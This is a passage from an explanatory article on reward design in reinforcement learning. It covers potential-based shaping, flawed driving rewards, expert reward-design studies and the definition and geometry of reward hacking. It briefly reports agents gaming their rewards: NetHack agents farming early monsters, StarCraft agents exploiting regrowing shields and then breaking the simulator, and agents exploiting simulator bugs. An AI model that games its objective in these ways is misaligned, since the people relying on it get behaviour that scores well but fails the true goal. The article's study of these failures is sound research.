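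The whole ranking of policies therefore stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The sum cancels in the same way for finite and continuous state spaces.

A potential function Φ can replace the reward for waiting by the door. Let Φ be 1 when the cart is within a metre of the door and 0 otherwise, including after the cart has gone through.

| What the cart does | Extra reward |
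|---|---|
| Comes within a metre of the door | +0.99 |
| Stays there for another second | −0.01 |
| Goes through, or moves away again | −1 |

A cart that waits at the door forever gains 0.99 on arrival and then loses 0.01 a second, and the discounted sum of those losses is also 0.99. A cart that goes through the door a second after arriving gains the same 0.99 and then loses 1 point, which the discount reduces to 0.99. Both totals are zero, so the cart delivers its parcel to earn the bonus of 10. During training, the agent still gets an immediate reward for coming near the door.

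The designer can multiply the potential-based term by any weight, even a negative one, without changing the best policy, whereas the weights on speed and time determine how fast the cart travels. But the theorem guarantees only that policies keep their ranking under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the original reward ignores broken glassware, adding a potential won't make the best policy drive the cart more slowly.

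### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based term can make a suboptimal policy look best.

A term that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. Suppose the designer gives the cart 0.05 points for each second it spends near the door, and waiting there forever is worth only 5 points after discounting. The cart will still go through the door if the bonus for doing so is 10 points, but it will wait if the bonus is 4. The designer therefore has to know the bonus and the discount factor to tell whether this term is safe, whereas a potential-based term is safe for any bonus.

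The undiscounted case gives some intuition for the converse. According to Brown University's slides, the added rewards should sum to zero around any loop of states. If the sum were positive for some loop, there could be a task in which the agent does better by circling forever than by finishing. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened the 1999 result by showing that potential-based terms are still the only safe additions even when the designer knows certain things about how the environment moves between states.

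### The end of a run

When a run stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where the run stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1000. The second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, moving to the first gives 1000γ and moving to the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first, which earns nothing, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly every value a designer would use is above that.

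The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends. Grześ applies this to time limits too, so if a run stops after 1,000 seconds with the cart halfway along the corridor, that position has zero potential for that run. The position can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue past it.

A potential that changes during training needs similar care. Bahrpeyma (2026) states in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee still holds if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and adds the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Many algorithms store past steps and reuse them later. If the program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the sum no longer telescopes.

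### Why learning can still be slow

The theorem guarantees that the added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that the agent will find that policy sooner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) covers a common family of algorithms that estimate the return from each action in each state and update those estimates with experience. It shows that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state. The potential is in effect a first guess at the value function, and a bad guess can slow learning.

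Even a sensible potential can give misleading rewards at individual steps. If Φ is minus the distance to the door in metres and γ is 0.99, a cart parked 80 metres from the door has a potential of −80 and earns 0.99 × (−80) + 80, or 0.8 points, for each second it stands still. If it backs away by half a metre in a second, it still earns about 0.3. If Φ is instead the distance already covered, a cart that has covered 80 metres loses about 0.3 points when it moves half a metre forwards in a second. These rewards don't change the best policy, because their discounted total is the same for every policy, but an agent early in training has seen only a few of them, so they can mislead it.

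Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 2009 result that every continuous potential gives some rewards with the wrong sign. In one test, an agent had to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one. The potential rose as the agent neared the goal, which is a perfect guide in an empty grid. They varied the agent's initial estimates and added different constants to the potential. When the only reward was 1 point at the goal, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the initial estimates.

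In a second version, the agent lost 1 point at every step. The matching constant lowered the potential to about −20 everywhere except at the end of a run, where it had to be zero. Ending a run therefore earned the agent about 20 points, even if it had only run out of time. Some agents learned the task very quickly, while others kept going back to a place where an earlier run had timed out. Those agents might have learned better with more training, but requiring zero potential at the end of a run, which keeps the best policy unchanged, had made that policy harder to find.

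### A humanoid learns to run

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or simple machines. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled leg joints. The basic reward had eight terms, two for following commanded speeds and six for things like smooth movement and not falling. The researchers added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical posture. One group of agents received these as ordinary rewards at every step. Another group received the same three functions as potentials, so these terms rewarded only improvement. A third group had only the basic reward.

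After ten training runs in each group, all three groups performed about equally well on the basic reward. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. Agents trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

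The largest difference came from multiplying each shaping term's weight by factors from 0.1 to 10. The potential-based agents changed little, but with ordinary shaping, large weights made the agents concentrate on the shaping terms at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body did the most harm, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Even at the normal weights, ordinary shaping kept the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the researchers had chosen, while the potential-based agents ran at 0.639. That height was probably a little low for running, and only ordinary shaping held the robot to it.

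The experiment doesn't quite test the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount factor inside the shaping term, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while discounting the return at 0.99. This gives up the guarantee, but a little algebra shows by how much:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is a proper potential-based term. The remainder is an ordinary reward of 1% of Φ at each step. Multiplying the weight by 10 raises this reward to only 10% of Φ, which may be why the agents tolerated such large changes. This tolerance seems more valuable than a small gain in speed for a designer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights.

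### How a small reward for a means takes over

Even a small ordinary reward for a means can keep an agent away from the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows this with a reward of M/20 per step and a goal worth M, and also works out how small such a reward can be and still have this effect. Its example has three states: a common state with reward 0, the means with reward −1, and the goal with reward M. In each state except the goal, the agent can stay or try to move on. Leaving the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε per step, moving from the means to the goal always succeeds, and the goal always leads back to the common state. The paper measures success by the average reward per step over an endless run.

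Take ε = 0.01 and M = 1000. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal, and averages

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 9.8 points per step

If the designer gives the agent a bonus for being at the means, instead of subtracting 1 point, staying there becomes the best policy once the bonus exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 9.9 points. A bonus of 10 points, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, is enough to stop the agent from ever reaching the goal again. Under the true reward, the agent then averages −1 per step, the worst possible result in this example.

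The delivery cart has the same problem if it has to fetch a new parcel after each delivery. At 5 metres per second, a round trip of the 100-metre corridor takes 40 seconds, so a bonus of 10 per delivery averages 0.25 points a second. A reward much larger than that for each second spent near the door would stop the deliveries, even though 0.3 looks small next to 10.

The paper's theorem concerns proxy rewards that confuse how good a state is in itself with how much reward it leads to. The paper models such a proxy as a blend of the true reward and the value function, with weight β on the value function. However small β is, the best policy under the proxy stays at the means forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a β of 2% is enough. The proxy then gives about 19 points at the means and 1000 at the goal, taking the common state as 0, so staying at the means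 averages about 19 points per step, compared with 10 for pursuing the goal.

The same value function would have worked very well as a potential. Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of it, and Müller and Kudenko note that when Φ is the exact optimal value function, every best action receives a total reward of zero and every other action receives less. Used as a potential, the value function rewards the agent once for reaching a state that is a means to the goal and adds nothing for staying there, whereas an ordinary reward would be given again at every step the agent stays.

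The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that real rewards are unlikely to be exact blends of this kind. It predicts similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay at a valuable stage on the way. One of its examples is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key it needs to finish the level. In 2018, researchers trained an agent to play the game using a reward learned from people's judgements, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

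## How expert designers' rewards hold up when checked

Most of the faults described so far came from worked examples or from tasks that researchers built to expose them. Two groups have also checked rewards written by experienced designers. One collected published rewards for self-driving cars, and the other watched experts write rewards for a small test task.

### Published rewards for driving

In a review first posted in 2021, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train cars to drive. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, plus several from respected venues for driving research. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole task. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they wrote to the other nine research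 teams.

The simplest test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, which anyone would prefer, it stays parked. If the reward function gives the crash a higher return, it is wrong, and a designer can check this with arithmetic before training anything. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a small example. A car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 point for crashing ends with 3 points, while the parked car has 0.

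Nine of the ten rewards allowed this calculation, and seven of the nine preferred the crash.

One of the seven, published by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka in 2019, shows how this happens. Every tenth of a second, the car gets points equal to its speed in metres per second or 10 minus that speed, whichever is smaller, and loses 0.1 points. The best speed is 5 metres per second, which earns 4.9 points each time. A collision takes away 10 points, which the car can make up in just over 0.2 seconds at that speed. A car that drives at the best speed for 20 seconds and then crashes has a return of 970, while one that stays parked until the 50-second time limit has a return of −50.

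A reward that penalizes a certain crash too lightly will also penalize a possible one too lightly. This matters even if nobody intends to use the reward to choose between a certain crash and a parked car, because the same weights determine whether a car should squeeze through a narrow gap to save two seconds.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Preferring a parked car to a certain crash is a low standard. Any real drive has some chance of ending in a crash, so a reward function also determines how much risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues measure this with an *indifference point*, the probability p of arriving safely at which the reward ranks setting off and staying parked equally:

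return if parked = p × (return if the car arrives) + (1 − p) × (return if it crashes)

At that probability, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. It also drives half a trip before the crash itself, so the distance it covers per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

In their example, arriving is worth 10, staying parked −5 and crashing −10. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected reward when the car arrives safely 25% of the time, or once for every three crashes. If each trip is 1 kilometre long, a car that crashes every 0.83 kilometres on average scores as well as one that stays parked.

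Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with estimates of how far American drivers travel per police-reported crash. They used figures for 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash most often per mile, and made a rough estimate for drivers of that age who are legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

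Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection passed the first test, as one of the two that ranked the crash below the parked car, but it does badly on this one. It gives 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Suppose a crossing takes five seconds and a car that never sets off waits until the 20-second time limit. A safe crossing is then worth 0.75, a crash halfway about −10.1, and waiting −1. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would average about −0.8, so this reward would rank it above the car that waits.

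These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths that the papers didn't always state. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Still, better assumptions are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip is worth 100 points, staying parked is worth 0, and the designer wants at least a million kilometres per crash. At that limit, a car crashes once in 100,000 trips and earns about 10 million points from the others. For driving and staying parked to score equally, the trip that ends in a crash must therefore have a return of about −10 million. The fixed crash penalties in the ten papers ranged from 1 to 100 points, although the scales of their other terms varied.

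The calculation also distinguishes between delivery bonuses of 41 and 400, which lead to the same behaviour in an empty 100-metre corridor. Before the bonus, the best trip loses 40 points. Suppose the designer adds a 100-point penalty for hitting someone, which ends the run, so a crash halfway has a return of −120. With a bonus of 41, a safe trip is worth 1 point, so the cart has to make 120 safe trips per crash to do as well as staying parked. With a bonus of 400, a safe trip is worth 360 points, so the cart does as well as staying parked when it crashes on three trips out of four.

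A designer still has to decide how many kilometres of driving should offset one crash. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, partly because governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. If a 10-kilometre trip is worth $20 to its passenger, 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million kilometres, would offset one death. Fuel, repairs and delays could also be expressed in money, although a passenger's fear would be harder to price.

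### Would a large penalty stop the car from learning?

One objection to large crash penalties is that they teach a car not to move. A car crashes often early in training. If the penalty for each crash is 10 million points, staying parked scores higher than the car's current policy, so the algorithm learns to stay parked and the car gets no driving practice. On this view, lenient penalties are a practical necessity.

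Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small crash penalty and raise it gradually to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is then a temporary aid to learning, and the final reward still describes what people want. They also point out that a penalty's effect depends on how well the car drives, so a fixed penalty that suits the start of training will generally be too small once the car drives better.

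This reply seems right about what the reward should be, but it leaves open whether training would work. Knox and colleagues didn't test either method and list doing so as future work. Learning software can also shrink a large penalty, because some programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns about this with an example in which a collision loses 1,000,000 points and arriving earns 1. If the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a crash becomes only as large as the reward for arriving.

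### Rewarding a style of driving

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping rewards, and another two arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles or keep the steering wheel straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight discussed whether its shaping terms might change the best policy, or separated those terms from its true reward. Only Jaritz and colleagues, who wrote the reward for the racing game, mentioned any harm. They reported that their car didn't take the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged.

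### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent and watched what it did. Then they kept changing the weights or features and retraining until the agent drove acceptably.

Trial and error does catch gross mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect the designers had already removed them through tuning. They also approve of trial and error for adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when an agent's behaviour makes the designer realise they want something different.

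Knox and colleagues worry mainly about overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Similarly, a reward that the designer tunes with one algorithm, on a few roads and with short training runs, may work only in those conditions. The researchers suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial ones, which gives it more time to find a flaw in the reward that did not show up in the trials.

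*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most driving rewards were still plain sums or sums with hand-tuned weights, and that designers had no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives. The only method it found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' list of eight checks, which it criticised as hard to apply by hand. That criticism is fair for the check for loopholes, since a designer can't imagine every way to exploit a reward, but it is much less convincing for the crash test, which requires only two returns.

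### The same reward under different settings

Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used it to design their most recent reward. They then tested whether rewards overfit.

The study used a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat in the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps in a run as possible.

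The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step specifies the task exactly.

Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded obviously wrong combinations, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents with each reward under each of several settings, then ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

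| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

How well a reward worked under one setting gave almost no indication of how well it would work under another. For example, one reward gave the agent 0.1 points at each step when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, and subtracted 1 point otherwise. Across 1,000 repetitions, agents trained with it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

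Part of this is unsurprising. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent gives almost no weight to food ten steps away. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. But changing the learning rate, which sets how far the algorithm adjusts its estimates after each step, reordered the rewards almost as much, even though that rate has nothing to do with what the designer wants.

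The choice of algorithm also mattered. Booth and colleagues tested 107 expert-written rewards with four learning algorithms. Five of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. With one reward, agents accumulated 232,055 steps without hunger under the DDQN algorithm and 107 under A2C. A researcher who tuned this reward with DDQN and then used it to compare the two algorithms would wrongly conclude that A2C can't learn the task.

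### Thirty experts write four numbers

The experts were 30 people from four American research universities who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Each received $40, and the ten whose agents did best would get another $10. The first 12 worked on the larger grid and struggled so much that Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 the smaller one.

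To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues computed a best policy for each one and measured how long that policy kept the agent from being hungry. This separates mistakes in the reward from failures of learning. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 experts, or 53%, wrote rewards that failed to describe the task, even though each reward had only four numbers and the experts knew the food and water could be in any two corners.

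The transcripts suggest that this happened because most of the experts (83%) judged the states one at a time, giving the best state the highest number, the worst the lowest, and the other two something in between. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both, which seems sensible. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, because the participant thought it was better to avoid thirst than hunger. But an agent that stays at the water is hungry and not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 at nearly every step. If it leaves to eat, it will sooner or later get thirsty at the food and lose a point for almost every step of the walk back. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which leaves the agent hungry for the whole run.

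This is the same mistake as rewarding the cart for every second it spends near the door. Another participant explained that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward function this participant submitted gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

All but one of the experts added shaping, although the algorithms could learn from the plain reward of 1 point per step without hunger. The experts also overfitted their rewards. For the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward they had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), an abandoned reward did much better than the submitted one under at least one algorithm. One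 expert abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

That definition of overfitting is loose, since an abandoned reward had to do better under only one of three algorithms, and the comparison ignored the settings the expert had chosen. The finding that 53% of the rewards were wrong is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm.

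### From the grid to continuous tasks

Hungry Thirsty has discrete states. For any placement of the food and water, the smaller grid has 64 of them, from 16 positions and four combinations of hunger and thirst. The participants also had only an hour, and a professional with several weeks might well notice an agent that never eats. The study therefore doesn't show how often experts get rewards wrong when states are continuous.

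Experts made mistakes even when the reward had four numbers and the task had 64 states, which suggests that continuous states aren't the original source of the difficulty. Continuous states do make those mistakes harder to find. Booth and colleagues could compute a best policy for every reward and see which rewards were wrong. Nobody can normally do this for a walking robot with 14 reward terms, so the designer sees only the policies that training finds. If the robot walks badly, the fault might be in the reward, the algorithm or the length of training.

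Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first. This prevents tuning from changing the goal unnoticed, but the designer still has to get the first function right.

### A score for agreement with a person

The crash test asks whether a reward agrees with people about one pair of outcomes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended it to many pairs and called the resulting score the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person ranks a set of runs, the designer computes each run's return under the proposed reward, and the coefficient is the value of Kendall's tau between the two rankings. If neither ranking has ties, this is

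(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The version for rankings with ties adjusts the denominator. The person can also rank gambles, such as a policy that usually reaches its destination but sometimes crashes.

For example, suppose a driving reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (arriving, staying parked, crashing and the gamble) make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

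The score requires only a person's judgements, not a true reward function. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Adding a potential-based term doesn't change it either, provided the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, but the proof of this covers only endless runs.

However, the result depends on which runs the person ranks. For example, suppose the cart carries glassware that breaks above 6 metres per second, and the reward for urgent jobs has weights of 4 on time and 0.04 on v². If the person ranks trips at 4, 5 and 6 metres per second, they prefer the faster ones, as the reward does, and the coefficient is 1. If a trip at 10 metres per second replaces the slowest, the reward ranks it first but the person ranks it last because the glass breaks, and the coefficient falls to (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues therefore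 recommend ranking runs that show clearly different behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. But a designer who doesn't know that glass can break at high speed may not think to include a fast trip.

People can't rank thousands of runs, so it also matters how many are enough. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 25 runs raised this to 0.93. A continuous task with more kinds of behaviour would probably need more runs.

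The coefficient also counts every pair equally. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, so a reward that misorders one pair scores 0.97, whether it swaps two nearly identical trips or ranks a crash above a parked car. An agent that optimises this reward could end up doing whatever the reward overvalues. When some outcomes must not happen, checking individual pairs is safer than relying on the coefficient.

### Does the score help designers?

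Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Everyone could watch videos of 12 runs and see a ranking of them, which they were told came from an expert. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the better one 65% of the time. Seeing each reward's coefficient as well raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the disagreements raised it to 95%. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to decide faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times didn't include the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

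The study's setup favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, which also decided which reward was better, so the coefficient summarised nearly the same information that the participants' choices were scored on. A real expert would be less consistent. Designers also have to write a reward, not just pick one of two.

A follow-up with a continuous task removed some of these limits. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set the reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The spacecraft's state includes continuous positions, speeds and angles, and the reward has eight features, such as progress towards the pad, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers had picked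 the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs.

Every participant could see the return their current weights gave each clip in a pair. Six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the spacecraft landed on the pad.

| Who set the weights | Landings on the pad | Average number of adjustments |
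|---|---|---|
| Five practitioners without the coefficient | 20% | 50 |
| Six practitioners with the coefficient | 63% | 44 |
| The simulator's default reward | 100% | – |

Those who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were so small that the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and the standard error of the 20% figure is 20 percentage points. With five people, a standard error that large is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did.

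The default reward shows that suitable weights existed for these features, so the low scores came from the weights alone. Finding suitable weights was hard partly because they had to differ greatly in size, as the default weights do. Similar weights for all eight features don't work. The participants also couldn't train an agent to test their weights, because that would have taken too long. A designer who could watch the spacecraft hover or miss the pad would probably have done better than 20%, at the risk of overfitting the reward to the algorithm.

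Language models have trouble with the same job. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for three continuous tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling cars on a highway. Each task had two alternative true rewards, six in all. Gemini worked from very detailed descriptions of these rewards, which another language model wrote after reading their code. The researchers used the coefficient to compare Gemini's rewards with the true ones across 500 runs. The average score was 0.21 or lower for three of the six and between 0.58 and 1 for the others. Gemini wrote each reward without training an agent or seeing any runs, so these scores don't show what it could do with feedback. But it had a far more exact description of the goal than a designer usually gets from the people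 a reward is meant to serve.

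## Reward hacking: what it is and when it can happen

An agent hacks its reward when it switches to a policy with a higher return under the proxy reward but a lower return under the true reward. Suppose the true weights for the 100-metre corridor are 1 on time and 0.04 on v², but the designer sets the weight on v² to 0.01.

| Speed (m/s) | Return under the written weights | Return under the true weights |
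|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −42.5 | −50 |
| 4 | −29 | −41 |
| 5 | −25 | −40 |
| 8 | −20.5 | −44.5 |
| 10 | −20 | −50 |

Up to 5 metres per second, going faster increases both the proxy reward and the true reward. Between 5 and 10, going faster still increases the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Speeding up from 5 to 10 gains the agent 5 points of proxy reward and loses 10 points of true reward, which leaves people no better off than if the cart moved at 2.5.

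If the motor can't drive the cart faster than 5 metres per second, the best policy under either set of weights is to drive at 5. The designer could test the cart for years without finding the mistake, which could then show up when someone fits a stronger motor.

The pattern in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes the common version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It gives the example of a student whose exam results reflect what they know until the pressure to do well makes them cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 competition in the dungeon game *NetHack*, where winning is so rare that designers usually train agents on the game's score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on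 the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

### Faults that look like reward hacking

A cart that crawls because its training stopped too soon also has a low true return. But its proxy return is low too, so the problem is the training.

Behaviour alone may not show which fault is present. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal, which is eight steps away. Falling into a pit ends the run and normally loses the agent 10 points. The nearest pit is four steps away, and the discount factor is 0.95. Students can change the pit's reward and watch what the agent learns.

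| Reward for the pit | Return from going to the pit | Return from going to the goal | Where the trained agent went |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | the pit, in 10 runs out of 10 |
| +20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | the pit, in 10 runs out of 10 |

Under the written reward, the best destination switches from the goal to the pit when the pit's reward passes 7.774. With a reward of 20, the pit is therefore the best destination, and the agent found it. The goal is still best when the pit's reward is 5, but the agent kept falling into the pit before it could discover the goal. Jueng calls this a failure of exploration and admits to having first mistaken it for reward hacking.

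The written reward is partly at fault even at +5. An agent that wanders forever has a return of −2 under both the edited reward and the original one. Switching from wandering to falling into the pit raises the edited return to 4.0 and lowers the original one to about −8.9, so that change fits the definition of reward hacking. Poor exploration then kept the agent from moving on to the goal. Jueng's comparison shows that better training would have fixed the behaviour at +5 but couldn't have fixed it at +20.

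With continuous states, a designer usually can't compute the best policy, but can often compare the trained agent with a sensible hand-written policy instead. The agent is badly trained if its proxy return is lower than that policy's, but if its proxy return is higher and it still behaves worse, the reward is wrong.

A bug in the simulator is a different fault from a badly written reward. If the weights are right but the simulated cart jumps ten metres forward whenever it brakes hard, the agent will learn to brake constantly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls this *model exploitation*, where one policy beats another in the simulator but does worse than it in the real environment. The designer can detect it by running the policy in the real corridor and computing the same written reward there. The simulator was wrong if the return collapses, and the reward was wrong if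 the return stays high while people complain.

Some researchers use "reward hacking" for exploiting either a flawed reward or a bug in the program. Dharna and colleagues use it this way and call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. In one of their cases, agents in the game *StarCraft II* earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents broke the simulator itself. The distinction is still useful because a designer has to rewrite the reward to fix the first kind of problem and change the program to fix the second.

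An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. If the door was at the far end of every training corridor, the cart may have learned to drive to the far end, and would then drive past a door halfway along. Its proxy return would be low as well, so this wouldn't be reward hacking.

Some errors in a reward are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order, although it scores some unequal plans as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. In this example, leaving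 rooms out is safe as long as their combined value is no more than that of any single room included.

### The geometry of a wrong weight

With a reward built from features, a policy's return is the weighted sum of its feature totals, so changing the policy affects the return only through those totals. Speeding the cart up from 5 to 10 metres per second saves 10 seconds and adds 500 units of v². This changes the return by 10 − 0.01 × 500, or +5, under the written weights, and by 10 − 0.04 × 500, or −10, under the true weights. Any change that adds between 25 and 100 units of v² for each second saved also raises the return under the written weights and lowers it under the true ones.

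Such a change exists for any two sets of weights that point in different directions. Let w be the written weights, w* the true ones and θ the angle between them, and write |w| for the length of w. Consider this change in the feature totals:

d = w/|w| − w*/|w*|

Multiplying out gives

w·d = |w|(1 − cos θ)

w*·d = −|w*|(1 − cos θ)

Unless θ is zero, the first is positive and the second negative, so the change d raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Reward hacking therefore depends on whether the agent can reach two policies whose totals differ in a direction like d.

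The motor limit seemed to prevent this only because the table compared constant speeds. Suppose the cart drives 80 metres at 5 metres per second and the other 20 at 2.5. It takes 24 seconds, and its v² total is 450. A cart that holds 4 metres per second takes 25 seconds, with a total of 400. The uneven trip saves one second but adds 50 to the v² total, a trade within the range where the two rewards disagree. Its proxy return is −28.5 against −29 for the steady cart, and its true return is −42 against −41. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, even though neither policy needs a stronger motor.

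### When an imperfect reward is unhackable

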